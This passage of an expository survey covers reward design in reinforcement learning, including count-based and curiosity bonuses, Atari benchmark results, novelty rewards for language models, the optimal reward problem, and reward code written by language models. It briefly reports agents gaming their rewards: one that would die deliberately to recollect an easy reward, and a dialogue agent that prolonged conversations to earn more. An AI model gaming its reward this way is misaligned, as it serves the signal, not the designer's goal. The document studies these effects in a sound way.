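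Later work has extended the approach to other kinds of choice and made its results easier to interpret. Zhao and Liang (2023) applied adversarial IRL to taxi routes in Shanghai. Liang and colleagues (2025) fitted a simple discrete choice model to the output of a deep IRL model so that planners could see the trade-offs. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) used the text of serialised fiction as the state and inferred what makes readers continue to the next chapter. They used the inferred rewards to compare pricing schemes and found that a publisher earns more by charging for the gripping chapters and giving away the weak ones.

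In transport, Tran and colleagues judge the evidence strongest on planning across large networks, rewards that depend on context, and learning from incomplete trip records. They found much less evidence on what happens when a city actually introduces a toll or closes a road, or when a model trained on one network is used on another.

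## The case for giving agents intrinsic rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a demonstrator who can already do the task. Intrinsic rewards suit tasks where the designer can score success correctly but the agent almost never achieves it, as in NetHack.

An untrained agent acts more or less at random, then does more of whatever earned a reward. This works well in the three-cell corridor, where an agent choosing left or right at random reaches Goal after six steps on average. But if the corridor has 21 cells, with Goal as the last, and any step to the left ends the episode, the agent needs 20 correct choices in a row, which happens about once in a million episodes. Until then every episode returns 0, so the agent has no basis for preferring one policy to another. Potential shaping would help, but only if the designer knows roughly where the goal is. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018)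 note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that engineers often cannot write frequent, informative rewards for every task they want an agent to solve.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Andrew Barto each argued for giving the agent something else to learn from until it finds the task's reward. If it earns rewards for meeting new things, understanding its surroundings or gaining control over them, it will try many behaviours, and some may lead to the task's reward. What it learns may also help with later tasks. For example, an agent that learned to open doors because it was rewarded for finding new rooms will need less practice when a task involves a locked room.

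The idea of intrinsic rewards came from psychology. In 1959 Robert White described a drive to deal competently with one's environment, and a year later Daniel Berlyne described curiosity as a response to novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, traces the computational version to two proposals he made in 1991. In both, an agent learns to predict its observations, but one proposal rewards it when a prediction fails and the other when its predictions improve. By 2004 Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan were using such improvement as a reward for robots, while Barto and Satinder Singh were working on agents that build collections of reusable skills.

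### Counting visits

As before, the agent trains on

r = r_ext + β r_int

The simplest intrinsic reward depends on N(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s, including the current visit:

r_int = 1/√N(s)

The Nth visit to a state earns a bonus of 1/√N, so the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The agent only has to count its visits. The bonus uses a square root because the uncertainty in an average of N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where the agent's estimates could be furthest off. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites two proofs relevant to this choice. Strehl and Littman bounded how far an agent with a 1/√N bonus can fall short of the best policy. Kolter and Ng showed that a bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour,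 because the agent explores too little.

The bonus weight β determines when the task reward outweighs the bonus. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a room it knows well, which gives a task reward of 0.1 per visit, and a room that is new and empty. With β = 1, the new room gives more reward until its hundredth visit. In general, the two rooms give equal reward at visit (β/0.1)², so β = 2 delays this point to visit 400 and β = 0.5 brings it forward to visit 25. If β is below 0.1, the agent never has a reason to enter the new room, and it would miss a large task reward further in.

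Plain counting breaks down in a video game, where the same screen hardly ever appears twice down to the last pixel. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the tally with a density model, which estimates how probable each screen is in light of the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability the model gives to a screen just before training on it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model were a plain tally, with N̂ occurrences of this screen among n̂ screens, ρ would be N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would be (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving these two equations gives the *pseudo-count*

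N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 2. If it rises only to 0.021, the pseudo-count is about 20, because the model had little left to learn from that screen. Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost 0 the first time, then grew with the number of crossings even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-count was only a fraction of the true count, but it was higher for common events than for rare ones.

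*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) lists requirements the density model must meet for this to work, including that seeing a screen must never lower the probability the model assigns to it and that the model must learn more slowly over time.

### Paying for surprise and for learning

The *Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (ICM), which Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a modern version of Schmidhuber's reward for failed predictions. It pays

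r_int = ‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ is a network that condenses an observation into a list of features, and f predicts the features of the next state from the current ones and the action. The reward is the squared error of that prediction. A third network predicts which action the agent took from the features before and after a step. Training φ to make the action easier to predict keeps the features that the agent's actions affect and drops most of the rest, such as drifting clouds. The agent has to learn these three networks in addition to its policy.

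Prediction error has a well-known weakness: the agent can become stuck in front of something unpredictable, such as static on a television. *Random network distillation* (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, avoids one cause of this by giving the agent a prediction problem with no randomness in it. A *target* network f receives random weights and never changes. A *predictor* network f̂ learns to reproduce the target's output for each observation x, and the reward is its error:

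r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's output is meaningless in itself, but the predictor's error is high for unfamiliar observations because it has been trained only on observations like those the agent has already seen. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of another digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose. In principle, a powerful enough predictor could copy the target exactly and make everything look familiar, but ordinary training did not produce such a copy.

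Schmidhuber's other proposal was to pay for *learning progress*. If e_n is the model's error on some event and e_{n+1} its error after one more observation, then

r_int = e_n − e_{n+1}

If the agent's prediction error falls from 0.9 to 0.6, it receives a reward of 0.3. Television static gives no reward on average, however surprising each frame is, because the error does not fall. The agent must learn a predictive model and also measure how much each observation improves it, which Burda and colleagues describe as computationally demanding and hard to scale.

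*Information gain* measures the same kind of improvement in terms of probabilities. The agent keeps a distribution over possible models of its environment, and the reward is the distance between its beliefs before and after an observation:

r_int = KL(beliefs after ‖ beliefs before)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If an agent thinks a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, trying the handle shows which it is and gives a reward of 1 bit, while trying it again gives 0. In a large environment, the full distribution over models is usually too complex to compute, so agents have to approximate it.

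Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a suitable class of density models, the information gain from a state is at most 1/N̂. They concluded that curiosity and counting are "two sides of the same coin", and that a bonus of 1/√N̂ makes an agent explore at least as much as a bonus for information gain does. Together with Kolter and Ng's result, the bound means that rewarding information gain alone does not guarantee near-optimal exploration.

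### Paying for control and for distinct skills

An agent can know its environment well and still be unable to do much in it. *Empowerment*, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in the 2000s, rewards states in which the agent's actions make a difference:

r_int = max over p(a) of I(a; s′)

I is the mutual information between the action and the next state, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and the maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) over actions. In an open room where four moves lead to four different places, empowerment is 2 bits. In a dead end where three of the four moves run into a wall, it is 1 bit. To calculate empowerment, the agent must learn how its actions change the environment, and looking many steps ahead takes a lot of computation.

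*Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN), a method by Eysenbach and colleagues, extends this from single actions to whole ways of behaving. At the start of each episode the agent draws a skill number z at random, and its policy takes z as an extra input. A classifier q learns to guess the skill from the states the agent visits. The reward is

r_int = log q(z | s′) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. With ten equally likely skills, a state from which the classifier is 90 per cent sure of the right skill pays ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. A state that leaves it guessing pays 0. The agent must learn both the skills and the classifier, and it can collect the full reward from ten skills that are easy to tell apart but of no use for any task.

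### The Atari results

Results on old Atari games made these rewards popular. The standard hard case was *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores rooms full of traps and even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. Most agents before 2016 averaged a score near 0 and saw few of the 24 rooms on the first level. Bellemare and colleagues added a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01) for each screen, where N̂ is the screen's pseudo-count. The bonus is 0.5 for a new screen and about 0.05 once the pseudo-count reaches 1. Within 50 million frames their agent was consistently getting through 15 rooms, and by 100 million frames one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points.

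Two years later, Burda and colleagues' best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. To their knowledge, it was the first to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Most of their runs used nearly 2 billion frames, though, so the improvement over pseudo-counts reflects more experience as well as a different bonus.

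Burda and colleagues also counted future intrinsic rewards across games, instead of stopping when the player died. If death cut off all future intrinsic reward, the agent would learn to avoid a difficult jump towards what might be a secret room, even though it could start again and see the room later. The researchers could not do the same with the game's score, because an agent could then keep collecting an easy reward near the start and dying deliberately to collect it again. The agent therefore learned two value estimates, one for each kind of reward, and added them together.

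Agents can do well in games without being trained on the score. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, including the Atari games. The agents did surprisingly well, and in many games pursuing curiosity also raised the score. In the RND experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, one agent trained on the bonus alone found 21 rooms, and four of five runs reached a best score of 6,700. Exploration raised the score partly because a player has to pick up keys, which score points, to reach new rooms. Once those events became familiar, the agents were no longer rewarded for repeating them, so their scores did not stay high.

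Later systems far exceeded these scores. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, which builds on a novelty-reward method called Never Give Up, became the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. Go-Explore (2021) kept an archive of places it had reached, returned to promising ones to explore from there, and then used imitation learning to turn its best runs into a reliable policy. *Dynamic Memory-based Curiosity* (2022) introduced another bonus and reports better results than ICM and RND on most of the games tested. But Taiga and colleagues found that bonuses had no overall advantage over simple random exploration across the wider Atari set, so they are not a good default despite their success on the hard games.

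### Which intrinsic reward works best

*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) compared four of these rewards on MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. The agent sees only part of its surroundings and earns a reward only for finishing. The tasks were to cross an empty room, find a key and open a door, find a goal among four rooms, and open two coloured doors in the right order. Each method had 40 million frames and five runs per task. Kayal and colleagues took the best β for each method from earlier work or searched for it themselves.

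When the agent received a compact description of the grid, it learned fastest with a bonus based on visit counts on all four tasks. On the hardest, the large version of the key-and-door task, plain reinforcement learning performed poorly, while the agent with counts found the key and achieved the highest return, followed by ICM. When the agent received images of the same grids, most methods solved only the empty room. The counts now depended on a crude code that grouped similar images and missed important details. A bonus for keeping the policy random, which needs no measure of novelty, did slightly better than the others on two tasks.

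DIAYN did worse than plain reinforcement learning with both kinds of input. Kayal and colleagues had it learn skills for 25 million frames without the task reward, which left 15 million for the task itself, fewer than the other methods had. Lack of coverage cannot explain the result, because with grid descriptions DIAYN covered more of the environment than any other method on most tasks and still had the lowest returns.

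DIAYN came first in a very different test. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) trained agents in a simulated fruit fly body using 20 intrinsic rewards and no task reward. Every tenth of a second, the agent chose one of seven movements, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. The study compared the agents with real flies walking on a ball in darkness. In these flies, activity in one brain region weakly predicts the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead. Of the 20 rewards, DIAYN best matched the flies' behaviour and brain activity combined. It also reproduced much of the variation between individual flies, some of which favour left turns and others right. Learning distinct skills may therefore be a good model of why a population of animals explores in many different ways, even though it is a poor way to find one hidden goal.

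### Intrinsic rewards for language models

Reinforcement learning on language models often rewards only the finished answer, so the same shortage of reward appears when a model rarely solves a problem. Yang and colleagues point out that deciding what counts as new is an obstacle to using the older bonuses. Almost every long response is a string of words the model has never produced before, so a bonus based on a plain count would be the same for nearly all of them.

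*CDE* (2025) gives a larger bonus to responses that the model itself finds improbable, and to those on which several estimates of value disagree. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally while reading a text. If φ summarises the hidden states for a response, the bonus is

r_int = √(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ)

where the matrix Σ records the summaries of earlier responses. In a common version, Σ starts as the identity matrix and adds φφᵀ for each response. If φ has length 1 and every response so far has had the same summary, the first pays 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. This is the count bonus again, except that a response with a similar summary also uses up some of the novelty.

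In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) applied RND, which gives a bonus for novelty, to the hidden states of models training on mathematics problems. They gave the bonus only for correct answers, because a model rewarded for any novel answer would learn to write nonsense. Even so, adding the bonus directly to the reward slightly lowered the accuracy of all three models they tried.

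Splitting the work between two copies of the model gave better results. An *explorer* trains with the bonus and produces solutions. A filter discards those that are wrong, too long or repetitive, and keeps the shortest remaining one for each problem. A *student* learns to imitate these solutions, then trains with a reward for correctness alone. The full method uses several explorers and repeats the cycle, with each student as the starting point for the next round.

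| Model | Correctness reward only | Novelty bonus added directly | Separate explorers and student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.6% | 45.1% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.6% | 62.2% | 66.5% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 29.6% | 29.2% | 34.8% |

The figures are average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with the same number of reinforcement learning updates in each column. Training the smallest model four times as long on correctness alone raised its accuracy only to 47.3 per cent. Part of the gain may come from imitating short, correct solutions, since the other two columns also lack that step. Filtering the solutions matters, as students that imitated unfiltered ones did slightly worse on one competition benchmark than models trained the ordinary way.

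The best bonus weight changed as training went on. In a single round, 0.5 worked about best. Over four rounds, lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.25 beat a constant 0.5 in every round. This fits the two-room example, where a large β helps only while there is something left to find.

Agents that act over many steps can waste most of them. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, worked with ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as finding a mug, cooling it and putting it away. Every impossible command gets the reply "Nothing happens", and a trained agent may repeat one until its 50 steps run out. The researchers subtract one-fortieth of the reward for success whenever an observation repeats an earlier one from the same episode. The first failed command is not penalized because the reply is new, but every later failure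 is. Exact text matching is enough to detect repeats, so the penalty doesn't require a learned network. The agent also gains no reward from wandering, since a new observation earns 0.

Dupty and colleagues trained two otherwise identical copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 100 steps, one with the penalty and one without. With the penalty, the share of repeated observations in familiar homes fell from 59 to 37 per cent, and success rose from 39.1 to 57.8 per cent. In homes the agents had not trained in, success rose from 34.4 to 52.3 per cent. These results come from a single run per setting, but the gap is large. With longer training, the agent completed 94.0 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 78.3 per cent of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, against 90.6 and 67.1 per cent for the best earlier method they cite. They note that larger models may get stuck in such loops less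 often.

In conversation, the unknown territory can be the user. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a teaching agent on simulated students, some of whom preferred stories and others hands-on activities. After each exchange a second language model estimated the probability of each type of student, and the agent earned the increase in the probability of the correct one:

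r_int = p_after(true type) − p_before(true type)

This is potential shaping without discounting, with the probability as the potential. An AI judge preferred the resulting conversations to those of an agent without the bonus 75 per cent of the time for personalisation, but only 40 per cent of the time for overall quality. Using the increase in the logarithm of the probability instead won 74 per cent of comparisons on personalisation and 57.5 per cent on quality. When Wan and colleagues rewarded the agent at every turn with the probability itself rather than its increase, it learned to prolong conversations because each extra turn brought more reward.

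Finding something new helps an agent only if the agent uses it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted solutions to the tasks in the environments of language-model agents. The agents often found the solutions but ignored them in most runs, even with the best combination of prompts, tools and reasoning budget. Amayuelas and colleagues see this as evidence that current agents explore without being curious. In their view, a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, chooses actions that should improve those predictions, and keeps the improvement after the text of the episode is gone. The bonus in CDE does not meet this standard because it measures how unusual the model's own output is, not how the environment responds.

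One objection is that a language model's predictions already improve as observations accumulate in its context. Amayuelas and colleagues accept this, but reply that the model does not choose its actions to bring about the improvement, and loses it when the context is cleared. They point to WorldLLM as a system that comes closer to overcoming these limits. It keeps a written list of hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each round of observations and earns rewards for finding cases they fail to predict. Its developers tried both of Schmidhuber's 1991 ideas. Rewarding prediction error worked best, while rewarding learning progress did worse because the system could not estimate its progress accurately enough.

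## The case for searching over reward functions

Researchers often choose an intrinsic reward by training agents with several bonuses and several values of β, then keeping the combination that does best on the task. Searching over reward functions extends this procedure to the whole reward and selects the candidate whose trained agent best serves the designer's objective.

### The optimal reward problem

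Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this procedure into a formal problem, taking evolution as their model. Natural selection favours animals that leave many descendants, but an animal gets no reward signal for each descendant. It finds food, sex and play rewarding, and learns during its life how to get them. In the formal version, a *fitness function* F scores the agent's whole life and stands for the designer's objective. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward as

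r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)], where h is the life of agent A, learning from r, in an environment drawn from P

R is the set of candidate rewards, and P is the probability distribution over environments. In the inner level of the formula, the agent spends its life learning to collect as much of r as it can, without ever seeing F. The outer level searches over the candidates, comparing them by the average F of the lives they produce.

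The reward function r does not have to resemble F. R also includes the obvious candidate, which rewards the agent whenever its fitness goes up, so the best candidate in R always scores at least as high as the obvious one, and the interesting question is when it scores higher.

### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Suppose an agent moves along a row of cells numbered 0 to 5, with a wall at the left end and food in cell 5. Each meal puts it back in cell 0, and the designer wants it to eat as many meals as possible. The agent adds up the discounted rewards for each two-step plan and follows the plan with the highest total, choosing at random when plans tie.

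If the only reward is 1 per meal, every plan from cells 0, 1 and 2 is worth 0, so the agent wanders. It takes 12 steps on average to reach cell 3, where a plan can reach the food, and then 2 more to eat. In a life of 700 steps it gets about 50 meals.

If we add 0.1 to the reward for each step to the right, then with γ = 0.9 the plan "right, right" from cell 0 is worth 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, more than any other plan, so the agent walks straight to the food and gets 140 meals. A search could find this reward without anyone knowing where the food is. Given −0.1, 0 and 0.1 as candidate rewards for a step to the right, it would count 0, about 50 and 140 meals respectively, and keep 0.1.

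| Steps the agent looks ahead | Steps per meal, rewarded for meals only | Steps per meal, with 0.1 added for each step right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The extra reward compensates for a limit in the agent, so an agent without that limit gains nothing from it. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) state more generally in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that when an agent is limited in its ability to achieve its goals, the designer can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

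This planner only needs a hint about direction, which potential shaping could also provide. Other limits call for a reward that changes which behaviour is best. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same cell. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but its model bases predictions only on what the bird sees now, with no record of where it has just looked. Once the bird has found food somewhere, the model wrongly predicts food there again, and the bird gets stuck.

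| Reward | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|
| 1 per worm | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| 0.147 per worm, plus 0.989 × (1 − 1/c) at every step | 408.7 |

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action after 2 steps gives a reward of 0.49, and repeating it after 20 gives 0.94, more than six times the reward for a worm. The bird therefore keeps patrolling the corridors and eats the worms it comes across. Singh and colleagues point out that shaping could not produce this lasting change, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and under the bird's faulty model that policy gets stuck.

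The designer could instead fix the bird, for example by letting it remember which corridors it has checked. Singh and colleagues concede that an agent rewarded only for food would end up with the best policy, given a long enough life, a stable environment, and a learning method and state description that ensure convergence. But few agents have all of these, and fitness covers the whole life, including the time spent learning. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who make a similar argument about people. Someone who fully understood the world would do best, in evolutionary terms, by caring only about their number of descendants, but without that understanding it helps to value eating and sex for their own sake.

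However, an optimal reward is optimal for a particular kind of agent, so a designer who improves the agent may have to search again.

### Hunger, thirst and boxes

A short lifetime also limits an agent. In the hungry-thirsty experiment of Singh and colleagues, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a 6 by 6 grid divided into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and these locations stay fixed within a lifetime but vary between lifetimes. Eating removes hunger for one step. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each step. A thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking does not itself increase fitness.

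Each candidate reward assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers tried 3,240 candidates on agents that learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower for each step the agent is thirsty, although thirst does not appear in the fitness function. Every candidate that beat the best reward that ignores thirst had a thirst penalty, and 0.04 was the best size. Some candidates kept the agent free of thirst for far longer, but scored badly because they rewarded not being thirsty too much. With unlimited time, the agent would learn from the reward for food alone that a drink makes the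 next meals possible. The penalty lets it learn to drink in less time.

The small penalty for ordinary hunger also helps by making the agent explore. Its value estimates start near 0, so any action it has tried soon looks worse than one it hasn't. Candidates that rewarded eating and gave 0 otherwise did very poorly, presumably because they lacked this effect.

In a related experiment, Singh and colleagues hid the food in boxes. The agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards gave the agent −0.05 on most hungry steps but −0.01 when it was hungry and had just opened a box. With this reward, the agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and by the time food appeared it had learned where the boxes were and how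 to move between them.

A person watching might call this behavior play. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude that there is no sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. Both kinds emerged from the same search, and they differ in how directly the rewarded event contributes to fitness.

### From trying everything to following a gradient

Trying every candidate soon takes too much computation. The box experiment's reward contains only seven numbers, yet testing each candidate for 200 lives takes 10.8 million lives for each setting of the learning method. Evolutionary search reduces the computation by keeping the best candidates and varying them. Barto and colleagues mention that Niekum and others evolved rewards by genetic programming, in which the candidates are small computer programs. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic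 Rewards* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Jaderberg and colleagues used evolution in a capture-the-flag video game to set the rewards for events such as tagging an opponent who holds the flag. Evolution still takes a lot of computation because it can evaluate a candidate only by training agents on it.

Sorg and colleagues adjusted the reward gradually while the agent was acting. Their method suits an agent that plans, because a change in the reward changes the plan in a way that calculus can trace. Suppose the two-step planner chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and let x be the reward for a step to the right. From cell 0, the best plan that starts with a right step is worth x + 0.9x, and the best that starts with a left step is worth 0.9x. The probability of going right is then

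1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Raising x from 0 to 0.4 raises the probability of a step to the right from 50 to about 60 per cent. If steps to the right tend to come before meals, the algorithm increases x a little, and it repeats this adjustment as experience comes in. The method has formal convergence guarantees, but it improves only the reward and leaves the planner fixed.

### A gradient through the agent's own learning

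Most agents now learn a policy instead of planning from a model. For them, the reward affects behaviour indirectly, by changing how the policy's parameters move in training. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, found a way to differentiate through that movement. Let θ be the parameters of the policy π, and let r_w be an intrinsic reward computed by a neural network with parameters w. The agent first plays an episode and updates its policy on the sum of both rewards:

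θ′ = θ + α G ∇_θ ln π_θ(a|s)

This is the ordinary policy-gradient update, where α is the step size, G is the discounted sum of r_ext + β r_w from this step onwards, and ∇_θ ln π_θ(a|s) is the direction to move θ to increase the probability of the chosen action a.

The algorithm then works out how the new policy would have differed under a slightly different intrinsic reward. The extrinsic rewards do not depend on w, so they drop out:

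∇_w θ′ = αβ × (discounted sum of ∇_w r_w from this step onwards) × ∇_θ ln π_θ(a|s)

Next it estimates how the extrinsic return, J_ext, responds to a change in the new policy:

∇_θ′ J_ext ≈ G_ext × ∇_θ′ π_θ′(a|s) / π_θ(a|s)

G_ext is the extrinsic part of the return. Dividing by the old policy's probability corrects for the fact that the old policy produced the episode, which saves playing a second one. Finally, the chain rule joins the two results, and the intrinsic reward takes a step of size κ:

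w′ = w + κ × ∇_θ′ J_ext × ∇_w θ′

For example, suppose an agent makes a single choice between going right, which earns an extrinsic reward of 1, and going left, which earns 0. It goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and receives an intrinsic reward w for doing so. Both θ and w start at 0, and α, β and κ are all 1. The average policy update is 0.25 × (1 + w), so θ′ is 0.25, and each unit of w would have added another 0.25. At θ′ the agent goes right 56 per cent of the time, and its extrinsic return rises at a rate of about 0.246 per unit of θ′. The return therefore rises at a rate of 0.25 × 0.246, or about 0.06, per unit of w, so the update raises w to about 0.06.

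In this example the intrinsic reward only repeats the extrinsic one. It can be more useful when the extrinsic reward arrives late, because r_w can provide a reward at every step. But if the agent never earns any extrinsic reward, G_ext is always 0 and w never changes, so the method doesn't by itself solve a game like NetHack.

Zheng and colleagues added a learned intrinsic reward to a standard agent on 15 Atari games. This raised the agent's score on every game, and on nine the improvement exceeded 10 per cent on a scale based on human scores. The comparison favours their method because they searched over two extra settings for each game and reported the best result, while the standard agent kept its defaults. They did no such tuning for each robot in their tests on five simulated robots, where the extrinsic reward arrived only every 20 steps. The learned reward improved performance on four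 robots and reduced it on the fifth. A policy trained on the intrinsic reward alone did about as well as with both rewards on three robots, better on one and worse on one, so the intrinsic reward had evidently captured much of the task.

### Rewards learned over whole lifetimes

The 2018 method evaluates a reward by whether one policy update raises the return of one episode. This makes it hard to learn a reward for exploration, which may reduce the return now and increase it many episodes later. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, returned to the original problem and trained the reward to maximise the extrinsic return over an agent's entire life.

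Each life starts with a random policy and a new task. The agent trains only on the intrinsic reward, which comes from a network with a memory of the whole life so far. A life can contain thousands of policy updates, which is too many to differentiate through, so the algorithm differentiates through a limited number and uses a second network to estimate the extrinsic return for the rest of the life. When the life ends, the algorithm discards the policy and keeps the reward function for the next agent.

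One test had three objects whose rewards changed between lives. A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent concerned only with the current episode would choose C, which is worth 0.25 on average. If it instead tries A and C once each and then sticks with the better one, it averages about 0.40 per episode afterwards, and within two episodes this makes up for the reward lost by trying A. The learned reward produced this behaviour. It encouraged the agent to visit A and C in the first episodes and then to return to the better one, and it discouraged visits to B throughout.

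In another test, the agent had to find a hidden goal that stayed in place for 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged visiting new places until the agent found the goal, and then encouraged going straight back to it. A count bonus kept encouraging novelty after that, which hindered the agent's return to the goal. In a third test, the values of two objects swapped every 250 episodes. The learned reward began to penalise the object the agent currently preferred a few episodes before each swap, so the agent adapted faster.

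The learned rewards could also train agents unlike those that had produced them, including agents with reversed controls, agents that could also move diagonally, and agents that used Q-learning instead of the original algorithm. A rival method, RL², which carries over a policy with memory instead of a reward, learned faster when nothing had changed but did poorly with reversed controls. Zheng and colleagues explain that a reward captures what to do, while a policy captures how to do it. These results qualify the earlier worry that an optimal reward suits only one kind of agent, though all the tests were in small grid worlds.

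### Matching motivations

Wang and colleagues look for a reward that would push the agent in the same direction as the extrinsic reward. They call that direction a *motivation* and define it as the gradient of the expected return with respect to the policy's parameters:

z_ext = ∇_θ J_ext and z_int = ∇_θ J_int

The method adjusts the intrinsic reward to make the angle between the two as small as possible. An angle suits the purpose because the two rewards may have different scales. If z_ext is (3, 4) and z_int is (6, 8), the motivations match perfectly, although one is twice as long. If z_int is (4, −3), they are at right angles, and training on the intrinsic reward would at first do nothing for the extrinsic one. In practice the algorithm maximises a quantity that is easier to compute,

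z_ext · z_int − c‖z_int‖

where c is a small constant. Wang and colleagues prove that the gradient of the first term is proportional to the two-level gradient of Zheng, Oh and Singh. The proof treats the policy before and after an update as interchangeable, which is reasonable when updates are small. Matching the two directions along the path that training takes does not guarantee that the two rewards have the same optimal policy.

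The intrinsic reward here is a weighted sum of events a person has listed, such as "eat" and "drink". In a 5 by 5 version of the hungry-thirsty world, the method learned to value drinking as much as eating, although only eating earned extrinsic reward. It also beat the 2018 method, count bonuses and potential shaping on two other grid worlds and two simulated robots. In the robot tests, the extrinsic reward arrived only at the end of each run, but the listed events were ranges of the original step-by-step reward, such as "between 0.5 and 1". So the agent could still observe most of the information that the delay was meant to hide.

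Designers often have a rough reward in mind already, and Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, use the two levels to decide how far to trust it. One form of their reward is

r = f(s, a) + b₁ × primary reward + b₂ × designer's heuristic

The outer level adjusts the function f and the weights b₁ and b₂ to maximise the primary reward alone, so it can set b₂ to 0 if the heuristic does harm. In the three-cell corridor, where a bonus of 4.5 for entering B made the agent shuttle for ever, any b₂ below about 0.47 would send it back to Goal. The outer level also selects for rewards that work with a small discount factor, because an agent that barely looks ahead can do well only if the reward immediately shows which action is right.

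### Reward code written by language models

In all these methods, a person first chooses the form of the reward, such as a table, a network or a list of events. A language model can choose the form as well, by writing the reward as a program. For a robot that must open a drawer, the program might combine a term for the distance between hand and handle, a term for how far the drawer is open, and a penalty for jerky movements.

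Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, trace the development of these systems. Some early ones asked a language model for a reward at every time step, which took too much computation, and others had it write the reward code once without revising it. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, was the first to revise reward code in a fully automatic loop. It gives the model a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, and the model writes 16 reward functions. Eureka trains an agent on each function and scores the agents. It then gives the model the best function, with feedback from its training, and asks the model to improve it. Over five rounds, Eureka trains 80 agents.

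Later systems changed how the loop uses its trials. R* (2025) recombines parts of different reward programs, and CARD (2025) screens candidates before the compute-intensive training. RF-Agent (2026) arranges candidates in a tree and uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs, to choose which to revise.

MLREF, the system of Liu and colleagues, addresses the problem that a model rewriting a whole program may throw out a term that worked. It keeps a pool of named modules, each covering one aspect of the task, and builds each reward as a weighted sum:

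R(s, a) = w₁m₁(s, a) + w₂m₂(s, a) + … + w_K m_K(s, a)

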